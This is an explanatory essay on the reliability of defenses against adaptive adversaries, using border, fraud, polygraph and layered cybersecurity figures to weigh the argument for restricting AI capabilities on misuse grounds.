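# How Reliable Real-World Defenses Are Against Adaptive Adversaries

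## What is the argument about defense reliability, and what would test it?

An adaptive adversary watches a defense and changes method to get past it. Smugglers do this to customs officers, spammers to mail filters, card thieves to banks, and malware authors to antivirus companies. None of these defenses works every time. Airports, banks, customs services and nuclear inspectors have faced such adversaries for decades, and they and their auditors have built up a record, patchy in places, of how often the defenses fail.

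That record bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and policymakers think AI will give a great many people access to the means of mass harm, such as expert help with engineering a virus or breaking into a power grid. Defenses would then have to stop almost every attempt, because one success could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that since no society can count on doing that, governments must keep the capability itself out of most hands. The strength of this "diffusion argument" depends partly on how close to perfect working defenses get against people who are trying to get through them.

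### The steps

One of the clearest short statements of the argument comes from a critic. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a line of thinking common in AI safety circles. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, breaks it into five steps, roughly as follows:

1. AI keeps improving, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point those skills make it much easier for hostile people to do massive harm, for instance by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new biological weapon.
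3. The world contains enough such people, terrorist groups among them, that some will try.
4. Society has no reliable way at present to prevent these attacks, and even one could be catastrophic.
5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore strict nonproliferation, meaning measures that stop the dangerous models from spreading.

Toner thinks the first four claims are basically right but the conclusion is probably wrong. She thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and she would rather use the delay before a capability spreads to make society more resilient.

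Her list assumes that the capability will spread, but the essay explains why. Training the best model costs more each year, while matching performance that someone has already reached costs less. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the frontier, the most advanced systems at any moment, therefore has to cover only a few huge and expensive projects, while a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage, has to cover more every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary version of nuclear technology in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under scrutiny for the traces in the soil.

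The argument for strict nonproliferation also depends on the unstated premise that defenses cannot become reliable enough in time and at a price people would accept. The fact that society cannot reliably prevent such attacks today does not show that it could never learn to. The required reliability is high, since even a small share of misses, spread over enough attempts, lets an attack succeed.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

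In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument, and AI plays only a small part in his version. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would discover the method themselves. A ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder why, and some would guess right. Police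 could confiscate glass and batteries, but not all of them. A tiny fraction of people would want to use the weapon, out of ideology, revenge, greed, mental illness, or a wish to see what happens, and Bostrom expects that they would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited power to govern itself as a whole, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he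 thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could release a pathogen that killed billions in the same time, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

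Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, so the threat of punishment would not be enough. States would need to be able to stop, "with extremely high reliability", any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Where a single act could kill billions, he raises this to "virtually perfect reliability" and requires it of every state, since one lax country could allow the catastrophe. No state comes near this now, and he notes that murders still happen even though all states try to prevent them.

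Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destructive people a given technology would require. It might be one, hundreds, or many thousands. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within a range extending three to six orders below the number of willing people. Halving the number of willing people then removes 10 percent of the dangerous cases if the range covers three orders and 5 percent if it covers six, which matches his estimate. The same calculation would apply to a defense that stopped half of all attackers. The result depends heavily on assuming a very wide and even spread of possibilities, and someone who thought they knew roughly how many attackers a catastrophe would take could reach a quite different answer.

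Bostrom sketches a system that would satisfy the demand, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software watches for suspicious acts. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend it, but says he is setting out one consideration in its favor and leaving the rest, including the risk of tyranny, for others to weigh. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is carrying the world toward the easy-nukes case and worried about the downsides of relying on governance.

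### The nonproliferation case for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper Toner was answering, applies this kind of reasoning to AI and attaches a policy to it. It treats AI as a technology like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They worry that terrorists could use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids and water plants, or to carry out a biological attack. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a similar group guided by an AI system could do far worse.

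The argument is that attackers have the advantage in both biology and infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread. Infrastructure runs on old software that operators often cannot take offline to repair, so known holes stay open for years. An attacker needs only one overlooked hole, so the defender has to close them all. This leads to a proposed rule for technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses, which is that they should be allowed to spread where defense has the advantage. Where offense has the advantage, their spread should be limited if the harm could become catastrophic rather than stay local. The cautionary example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy spending.

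Under their controls, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Companies would guard model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Developers would also build safeguards into the models they offer, such as trained refusals, filters, and identity checks on customers.

None of these controls is perfect, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do not claim otherwise. They present location checks on chips as a way to reduce smuggling. They want security strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists, but consider it implausible to keep them from a superpower. Restricting access is therefore a defense too, and its adaptive adversaries are smugglers seeking chips, thieves seeking weights, and users trying to talk a model out of its refusals. Advocates of restriction cannot demand near-perfection from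 other defenses and exempt their own. Drug interdiction and nuclear safeguards resemble the nonproliferation plan more closely than airport checkpoints do, because they too try to keep a dangerous thing from reaching the people who would use it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats whether offense has the advantage over defense as an open question, though it cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the edge in biosecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper about cybersecurity, expects tight limits on access to cut misuse significantly. It also warns that such limits can leave defenders without the newest tools, and water utilities, schools and hospitals are already short of basic ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) grants that restrictions give defenders time against particular attacks on particular products, but argues that they help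 less against a whole class of capability that has already spread.

### Why existing defenses are a natural test

There is no record of defenses against AI-assisted pandemics, so the nearest available evidence is how well defenses have worked against other people who adapt. The proponents already use this kind of evidence when Bostrom cites the persistence of murder and Hendrycks and his co-authors cite missile defense. A fair test would look beyond examples chosen to make the point. If ordinary institutions routinely stop nearly all determined attackers, it looks hasty to move from "we cannot prevent this today" to "we must restrict access." If they routinely miss a tenth or a half, the burden of proof shifts to those who expect defenses to cope.

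Records of accidents and wear are not a substitute for tests against adaptive adversaries. An engineer can count how often a type of pump fails and expect next year's pumps to fail at about the same rate, because pumps don't adapt to inspections. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates the difference with Ice-9, an imaginary form of ice that would freeze any ocean it touched. It argues that the absence of Ice-9 in nature doesn't show that such ice is impossible, because water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of random shuffling have tried almost none of them. Someone who understood water would go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Similarly, a long period without accidental failures is weak evidence about what a clever opponent could find.

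A measured failure rate also becomes outdated as adversaries adapt. Spam and spam detection have evolved together for decades, as *Small models, big threats* (2026) observes, so a filter's score only measures how well it caught past spam. Hendrycks and his co-authors defend their safeguards with the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which each layer has holes but the next layer covers them. Layering works well against accidents, which strike the layers more or less independently, but an adversary searches for one attack that gets through every layer, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Adversaries may also avoid the defenses entirely. Bostrom notes that, without global coordination of laboratory rules, bad actors could "shop around" for laxer countries.

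Defenses also discourage some people from trying at all, but this helps least against the people the diffusion argument depends on, whom Bostrom defines as impossible to deter.

### The basic measures

Different industries report failure in different units, and the choice of unit can make the same defense look excellent or poor. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments of $50 each, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Its filter blocks 80 of the fraudulent payments and mistakenly blocks 500 genuine ones.

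| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of hostile attempts that the defense stops | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of hostile attempts that get through | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless items that the defense wrongly flags | 500 of 99,900, or about 0.5% |
| Loss rate | Harm as a share of all activity | $1,000 of $5 million, or 2 cents per $100 |

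A bank could lose only two cents to fraud per hundred dollars spent (its loss rate) even if one thief in five succeeded (its miss rate). If honest customers doubled their spending and the thieves changed nothing, the loss rate would fall by about half, but the miss rate would not change. Businesses mostly manage the loss rate because it measures what fraud costs them. The diffusion argument is about the miss rate, since its concern is the harm that a single success could do.

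### Misses against false alarms

Most screening systems give each person or item a score, and the operator chooses a line above which the system raises an alarm. Because hostile and harmless cases overlap in their scores, lowering the line catches more of the hostile cases but also flags more of the harmless ones, and raising it reduces both. A better test can catch more hostile cases while flagging fewer harmless ones, which moving the line can't do.

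The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines what happens when American agencies use lie detectors to look for spies among their own staff. Its example, as reported in The Vindicator's newspaper article *Are Polygraphs Lying?*, is an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 loyal employees, or about 200 for each spy caught. If the threshold for failing is raised so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, the test catches just two spies. These figures leave out countermeasures, and IT World Canada mentions studies suggesting that something as simple as silently counting backward can alter the body's responses. The National Academies' press release for the study, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), concluded that the government should not rely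 on the test to screen employees, even though it does much better than chance when investigators ask about a specific known crime.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the threat is rare. If one person in a million is plotting mass murder, a population of 10 million contains 10 plotters. The same sensitive test would catch eight of them, but it would also flag about 1.6 million innocent people, or 200,000 for each plotter caught.

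Where the operator draws the line depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bank that blocks too many genuine purchases annoys its customers, so it deliberately lets some fraud through. Bostrom supposes that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A recorded miss rate therefore reflects the operator's tolerance for false alarms as well as the limits of the equipment, and an operator with more at stake might lower it by accepting many more false alarms. But even when the polygraph flags 200 loyal employees for every spy, double Bostrom's ratio, two of the ten spies pass.

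## How reliable must defenses be when many actors can attack?

A polygraph that misses two in ten spies leaves two undetected in an agency with ten spies, and two hundred in an agency with a thousand. How reliable a defense must be therefore depends on how many people try to beat it and how many successes the defenders can tolerate. The diffusion argument assumes many attackers and a harm so great that even one success is too many. Those two assumptions are enough to work out a required catch rate.

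### From one attempt to a thousand

Call the miss rate p. A single hostile attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If N attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^N

If a defense catches 99 percent of attacks (p = 0.01), the chance of no breach is 90 percent over 10 attempts, 37 percent over 100, and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000. On average, ten of those 1,000 attempts get through.

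The same formula also gives the required reliability. For a 95 percent chance of no breach in 1,000 attempts, (1 − p)^1,000 must be at least 0.95. The thousandth root of 0.95 is about 0.99995, so the defense must catch about 99.995 percent of attempts, missing at most one in roughly 20,000. For the same 95 percent chance over N attempts, the miss rate can be at most about 0.05/N.

| Hostile attempts | Catch rate for a 95% chance of no breach | Catch rate for an even chance of no breach |
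|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.93% |
| 10,000 | 99.9995% | 99.993% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999995% | 99.99993% |

N, the number of attempts, is the most speculative number here. If one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which Bostrom thinks is on the low side, there are about 8,000 such people, and N reaches 1,000 if one in eight of them makes a single serious attempt. If only a handful of groups with the ambitions of Aum Shinrikyo ever try, N is closer to 10 and a catch rate of 99.5 percent would be enough. N also grows over time. A defense that just meets the 99.995 percent standard has a 60 percent chance of stopping all of 10,000 attempts and less than a 1 percent chance of stopping all of 100,000.

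Attempts are often not independent, which can help the defender. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that attacks by computer worms and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy uses the same technique. If a defense has a 1 percent chance of missing a particular worm, it has a 99 percent chance of stopping a thousand copies of it. The effective number of attempts, N, is therefore closer to the number of different methods than to the number of attackers, and a thousand people using the same method may count as a single attempt. Lohn also asks what would happen if AI agents became inventive enough to make each attempt different.

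### Adding layers

No single defense in ordinary use is guaranteed to stop 99.995 percent of attacks, so defenders use several layers. If k layers fail independently and each misses a share q of attacks, an attack gets through all of them with probability p = q^k. Four layers that each miss 10 percent give p = 0.0001, twice the permitted rate for 1,000 attempts. A fifth layer lowers p to 0.00001, well within the limit.

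Lohn applies the formula for repeated attempts to layered defenses, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − q^k)^N, where q is the chance that a layer fails, k is the number of layers, and N is the number of attacks. With five attacks on ten layers, each layer can fail 43 percent of the time while the chance of any breach stays at one in a thousand. Each additional, equally weak layer multiplies the number of attacks the defense can withstand at the same risk by about 2.3, so adding layers soon protects against very large numbers of attacks.

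Twelve such layers meet the target worked out above. Multiplying their miss rates of 0.43 gives about 0.00004, which means a 96 percent chance of no breach in 1,000 attempts. Eleven layers give 91 percent. Meeting the same target against a million attempts takes only eight more layers, or twenty in all. Defenders could also keep twelve layers and improve each one until it missed about 25 percent of attempts. On this arithmetic the diffusion argument looks much weaker, because the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attempts.

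The miss rates of the layers multiply, which helps the defenders but also means that slightly overestimating every layer leads to a large error about the whole defense. If each of the twelve layers misses 60 percent of attacks instead of 43 percent, the chance of no breach in 1,000 attempts drops from 96 percent to 11 percent.

Lohn gets a similar result for layers that only slow intruders down while defenders look for them. If defenders take about as long, on average, to find an intruder as the intruder takes to break one layer, about 37 percent of intruders get through each layer undetected. With around twenty layers, the risk of a breach across millions of attacks is one in a thousand. If attackers double their speed and defenders don't, the defense needs about twice as many layers. If both sides double their speed, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make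 more attempts each year.

### Attackers who keep their progress

We have assumed so far that an attacker who fails must start again with every layer intact. But real intruders may keep a stolen password or remember which flaw let them through the first firewall. Lohn models this by assuming that once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker.

Weak layers protect much less when an attacker can keep progress between attempts. Against twelve layers that each miss 43 percent of attacks, an attacker who starts over after each failure needs about 25,000 attempts on average. An attacker who keeps all progress gets through after about 16 failures. Against that second attacker, the layers help only if defenders notice some of those failures, expel the attacker, and repair what the attacker broke.

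In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt. Lohn puts the chance of any breach at just under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, their difficulty or the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in a hundred million.

The 5 percent figure is too optimistic because the formula behind it gives every attacker the average number of failures, although some attackers are luckier than average. On each try at a layer, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking it and a 4.75 percent chance of failing and being noticed, so the attacker gets past that layer undetected about 51 percent of the time. The chance of getting past all 15 layers is then about 4.5 in 100,000, and 100,000 attackers would achieve four or five breaches on average. With 22 layers,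 the chance of any breach falls back below 5 percent. Lohn's main point still holds, since seven extra layers are a small addition for holding off 100,000 attackers.

Weak layers need much better detection than strong ones. If defenders notice 5 percent of failures, nearly half of the attackers who keep their progress get undetected through twelve layers that each let through 43 percent of attempts. To restore a 95 percent chance of no breach against a thousand such attackers, defenders would have to notice about 96 percent of failures.

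The model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening and would fix the broken layer. That seems fair for software that defenders can repair quickly, but less so for hardware flaws, which can stay open long after they are widely known.

### One method that beats every layer

Multiplying the miss rates of layers gives their combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail once in ten cases, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

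Most real defenses lie somewhere in between. Suppose that a share c of attempts use a method that defeats every layer at once, while the rest face independent layers. The overall miss rate becomes

p = c + (1 − c) × q^k

The miss rate p cannot fall below c, however many layers the defenders add. With c at 1 percent, six layers that each miss 43 percent of attacks give a miss rate of 1.6 percent, and twelve or a hundred give 1.0 percent. At 1.0 percent, the chance of no breach in 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. To meet the 95 percent standard, c has to be below 0.005 percent, so adding layers can meet it only if the defenders have almost eliminated shared weaknesses.

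Here c is a share of attempts. A 1 percent chance that a universal method exists at all would be a much milder problem. In 99 cases out of 100 no such method would exist and the twelve layers would work as designed, so the overall chance of no breach would still be about 95 percent.

*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) measured how often pairs of security products miss the same exploits, which are pieces of code or data that take advantage of a software flaw. It used results from the security testing company NSS Labs, which had run 37 products against as many as 1,711 exploits. Depending on the types of product, pairs missed on average 1.3 to 5.8 times as many exploits as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. Adding a second device still cut the average miss rate for network defenses from 5.8 percent to 0.8 percent.

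The gap between expected and actual failures was far wider for longer chains of firewalls. Nine firewalls tested in 2013 missed 4 percent of exploits on average. If their failures had been independent, no exploit should have passed more than three of them, but eight passed all nine. Those eight were about 0.5 percent of the 1,711 exploits tested, roughly ninety times the miss rate that the 1,000-attempt standard allows. Frei blames vendors' reliance on the same threat research, which leaves their products with the same weaknesses.

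All of those exploits targeted flaws that were already public, and the testers only replayed them. An adversary with copies of the nine firewalls could run the same test in private, find the eight exploits that worked, and use only those. The nine firewalls together would then stop none of its attacks until someone repaired them.

### Why attacks find the shared weakness

Two defenses can miss the same attacks even if separate teams built them independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this with a result from research on software reliability. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, and an attack that is hard for one detector to catch is often hard for another. The share of attacks that both miss equals the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much the same attacks tend to be hard for both.

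Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of plain attacks and 19 percent of disguised ones, and half of all attacks are disguised. Each detector misses 10 percent overall, so both would miss 1 percent of attacks if their failures were independent. They both miss 1.8 percent, because nearly all the joint failures come from the disguised half. If the second detector instead missed 19 percent of plain attacks and 1 percent of disguised ones, both would miss only 0.19 percent, about a fifth of the rate under independence. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend choosing each layer for its strength against what the other layers tend to miss, rather than buying the two products with the best individual scores.

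Attackers choose how many of their attacks to disguise. If they disguise all of them, the share of attacks that both similar detectors miss doubles to 3.6 percent, while the share that both complementary detectors miss stays at 0.19 percent.

Making defenses different is hard. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, also found substantial overlap in their failures. If defenders come to rely on a few similar AI models to write and check their software, c could rise even as each layer gets better.

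Shared weaknesses cause trouble even without an adversary. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) lists common-cause failures among the reasons why safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, does not reduce to a set of independent limits. In 2008, an electrical fault there released tonnes of helium into the tunnel at a rate well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. But an electrical fault hits a shared weakness only by chance.

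An adaptive adversary raises c in several ways. The adversary learns from failed attempts where the layers are strong and concentrates later attempts elsewhere. An adversary who can retry with little effort can keep searching for a universal method, then use it every time until the defenders close it. The effort each attack requires also matters. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, guessing a separate password for each of several servers multiplies the attacker's work by the number of servers, but attacking through a single flaw that opens all of them takes hardly more work than attacking through a flaw in one.

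Adversaries also choose where to attack. Suppose smugglers can enter a country by ten routes, and defenses catch 99.995 percent of them on nine routes but only 90 percent on the tenth. If smugglers spread themselves evenly across the routes, about 1 percent get through. If they know about the tenth route, they all use it and 10 percent get through, because the stronger defenses on the other nine routes never encounter them.

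### Which advantages change which number

Cyber conflict researchers have long argued over whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side from that literature without trying to declare a winner. The arguments fit the arithmetic fairly well when each is matched to the quantity it mainly changes.

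| Quantity | Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (p) | Design the network they defend; can watch everything on it; can use as much computing power as they can afford; attackers must beat every defense; defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Choose whom to strike; choose when; choose the goal; defenders have to keep systems running, which delays repairs; defenders have more bureaucracy |
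| Shared weakness (c) | None on the list | Developers repeat the same flaw in many products; many systems depend on one component |
| Number of attempts (N) | Attacks take time; attacks risk retaliation; most attacks are illegal | Targets are easy to find |
| Breaches that defenders can survive | Can limit the damage in advance | Need only one success |

Three of the defenders' advantages reduce N, but two of them depend on attackers fearing retaliation or punishment, and the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual don't. The third advantage is that attacks take time. It could shrink if AI speeds up the slow stages of an attack, though Lohn notes that a campaign stays slow if any necessary stage stays slow.

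N and p also affect each other. Every extra attempt gives defenders another chance to identify the attackers, trace their equipment and block their method everywhere else. The formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is reasonable for someone probing websites from a country that will not extradite them, but much less so for a terrorist, who may well be arrested after a failed attempt.

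A weak attacker also has a chance against a strong defender because it needs only one success. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that finds and fixes a million methods of attack, and an inferior offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender's list covers 99.9 percent of the methods that the attacker might find, the chance that it covers all thousand is about 37 percent.

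### If some breaches are survivable

The 99.995 percent standard follows from the assumption that even one breach is intolerable. If society can absorb a few breaches in 1,000 attempts, the required catch rate falls quickly.

| Breaches that society can survive | Catch rate for a 95% chance of staying within the limit over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 99.4% |
| 100 | About 91% |

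If a society can survive one breach rather than none, the permitted miss rate is about seven times as high. If it can survive ten, the rate is about 120 times as high, a larger gain than most defenders could achieve by improving their detectors. The 1 percent shared weakness that made the twelve-layer defense inadequate would be acceptable to a society that could survive 15 breaches.

Defenders can sometimes change which row they are in by limiting the damage a successful attack can do. Lohn's examples for cyberattacks are secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots. Toner prefers resilience to strict nonproliferation for the same reason. Resilience helps least in the case that worries Bostrom most, a pathogen that could kill billions after one release. Defenders can't tolerate even one such release unless vaccines, treatments or protective equipment can contain an outbreak that has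 already begun.

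## How can a failure rate be known when successful attacks stay hidden?

Judging a real defense against a standard like 99.995 percent requires counting the attacks it missed as well as those it stopped. Stopped attacks are easy to count because customs officers log seizures and banks log blocked payments, but nobody logs the smuggler who drives through unnoticed. Criminologists call unrecorded crime the dark figure.

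Counts of caught attacks cannot make up for the missing count of successful ones. Suppose customs officers seize 100 loads one year and 150 the next. Their catch rate could have risen or fallen, depending on how many loads smugglers sent. If smugglers sent 400 loads and then 300, the rate doubled from 25 to 50 percent. If they sent 400 and then 1,000, it fell from 25 to 15 percent.

The official catch rate for the border between the United States and Mexico depends on how the people who got through are counted. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes two rates. The observational rate divides the number of people agents apprehend by that number plus the "got aways", people agents noticed but did not catch. The model-based rate relies on a statistical estimate of the crossings that nobody noticed. A column in The Hill puts the two rates for fiscal year 2017 at 74.5 percent and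 65.4 percent. So for every 100 people caught, about 34 others got through by the first measure and 53 by the second. The columnist trusted neither rate, arguing that nobody can calculate one without knowing how many people tried to cross.

That is too pessimistic, because there are several ways to estimate the number. Each has its own way of going wrong.

### Testing the defense on purpose

In a covert test, the defender or its auditor sends undercover staff to try to get a threat past the defense. The testers know how many attempts they made, so the denominator of the failure rate is exact. Covert tests are the main source of miss rates for airport checkpoints.

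The testers also choose the methods, which limits what the result means. If they follow a fixed script, they measure how the defense does against that script, while a real adversary would drop a method that failed and try another. Testers with inside knowledge may do better than most real attackers could. Agencies don't always make much use of the results either. FreightWaves' *GAO critical of “outdated” inspection practices at U.S. ports* reports that GAO recommended the US border agency adopt a policy of periodically analyzing its covert test findings as a whole.

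Tests are usually few, and a few clean results prove less than they seem to. With a miss rate of p, the chance of stopping all n attempts is again (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

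p ≈ 3/n

If a defense has no failures in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A defense that passes 30 tests could still have a failure rate as high as 10 percent, and one that passes 300 could have a rate as high as 1 percent. Showing that a defense meets the 99.995 percent standard would take about 60,000 tests with no failures, or about 95,000 with one failure.

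The record of actual attacks is even weaker evidence when attempts are rare. If a country has faced ten attempts to steal nuclear material and stopped them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26 percent, using the exact calculation because the rule of three is only rough for so few attempts. A defense that misses one attacker in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of stopping all ten. If nobody has ever tried, the record provides no evidence about the defense.

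For attacks on the scale that worries Bostrom, the dark figure consists mainly of failed attempts. A pathogen that killed millions would not go unnoticed, so governments can be fairly sure how many such attacks have succeeded. They know much less about how many people tried and gave up, or failed without attracting attention, so n, the number of attempts in 3/n, is itself a guess.

The bound also applies only to the methods tested. If a thousand tests of one smuggling method produce no misses, the 0.3 percent upper limit on the miss rate holds for that method alone.

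### Searching a random sample

Defenders can also estimate how many attacks they miss by searching some traffic at random. Suppose a million cars cross a border in a year, and officers who use their judgment about which to search find drugs in 500. They also choose 10,000 cars at random, search them thoroughly, and find drugs in 20. That is 0.2 percent, which implies that about 2,000 of the million cars carried drugs and that the officers caught 25 percent of them by judgment. Allowing for chance alone, 20 finds are compatible with anything from about 1,200 to 3,100 cars carrying drugs, which would put the catch rate between 16 and 41 percent.

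The method overstates the catch rate if officers miss drugs in the randomly chosen cars. If they hurry and find drugs in only 10, the estimated total drops to 1,000 cars and the catch rate appears to be 50 percent.

American officials have run programs of this kind for travelers, and GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found both kinds of weakness in them. Customs and immigration inspectors did not always follow the guidance on choosing the sample or search as thoroughly as the programs required. GAO concluded that the resulting statistics might not reliably show how many travelers were breaking the law.

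### Asking the victims

Victims know about many attacks that the authorities don't. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask a sample of people aged 16 and over what crimes they have suffered in the past year, whether or not they told the police. Using the survey, the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the year to June 2026. The public reporting service, Report Fraud, received 348,944 reports directly over the same year, or about one for every thirteen estimated frauds.

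An earlier ONS estimate of the share of frauds that victims reported was higher, at one in seven for the year to September 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. That figure includes reports to the police. The review notes that reports made to the police and other bodies don't always reach the national service, which may explain part of the difference. On either estimate, relying on the public's reports would miss well over four-fifths of frauds.

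Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, also pass on reports from their member companies, about 406,000 and 1 million respectively in the latest year. These reports cover frauds against the members, while the survey covers people in households. Adding them to the public's reports gives about 1.75 million, or 39 percent of the survey's total, but that figure isn't the share of surveyed frauds that the authorities hear about, because it mixes the two populations.

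Recorded crime figures can also change when the amount of crime does not. Reports from UK Finance rose 79 percent in a year, which ONS attributes mainly to increased engagement with UK Finance's members, while the survey's estimate of fraud rose 11 percent. The regulator withdrew the accreditation of recorded crime statistics in 2014 over doubts about data quality. A rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better recording.

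The survey misses some crimes too. It excludes businesses, tourists, and people living in care homes, student halls and prisons. Fraud against businesses is a large omission, since a separate Home Office survey that ONS cites found that 27 percent of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months. The survey also misses frauds that victims never noticed. Question wording can affect the results as well. After the questions about anti-social behavior changed in April 2025, the share of people who reported experiencing or witnessing it rose from 35.5 to 40.9 percent, and ONS said the new questions had inflated the increase.

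Even a perfect victim survey could not give a miss rate on its own, because it would leave out the attempts that banks silently blocked, which appear only in the banks' logs. Of the 4.2 million frauds estimated for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and those are the attacks that got through. To work out a miss rate, an analyst has to combine the survey with the logs, but the two may count attacks differently. A bank may log ten blocked payments where the victim would have described one fraud.

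### Estimating the whole trade

Smuggling leaves no victim to interview, so analysts estimate the size of the trade and compare seizures with it. If officials seize 200 tonnes of a drug and producers make an estimated 1,000, the interdiction rate is 20 percent, but if producers really made 1,600 tonnes, the rate is 12.5 percent. Differences in purity also distort the rate, because a kilogram seized on the street may be mostly filler, while production estimates usually refer to the pure drug.

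Analysts can instead use consumption to estimate the share of drugs that is seized. They divide the amount seized by the sum of that amount and the amount people use. This requires knowing how many users there are, and drug users are a hidden population too.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. Researchers apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to diseases, drug use and crime, using two lists of incidents in place of the two catches.

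Suppose the police know of 200 break-ins at a city's warehouses and an insurers' association knows of 150, with 30 on both lists. The police knew about 30 of the insurers' 150, or 20 percent. If the police are equally likely to know about any other break-in, their 200 cases are 20 percent of the total, so the total is about 1,000. As a formula,

N ≈ (a × b) / m = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

where a and b are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different break-ins, which leaves about 680 that neither source knows about.

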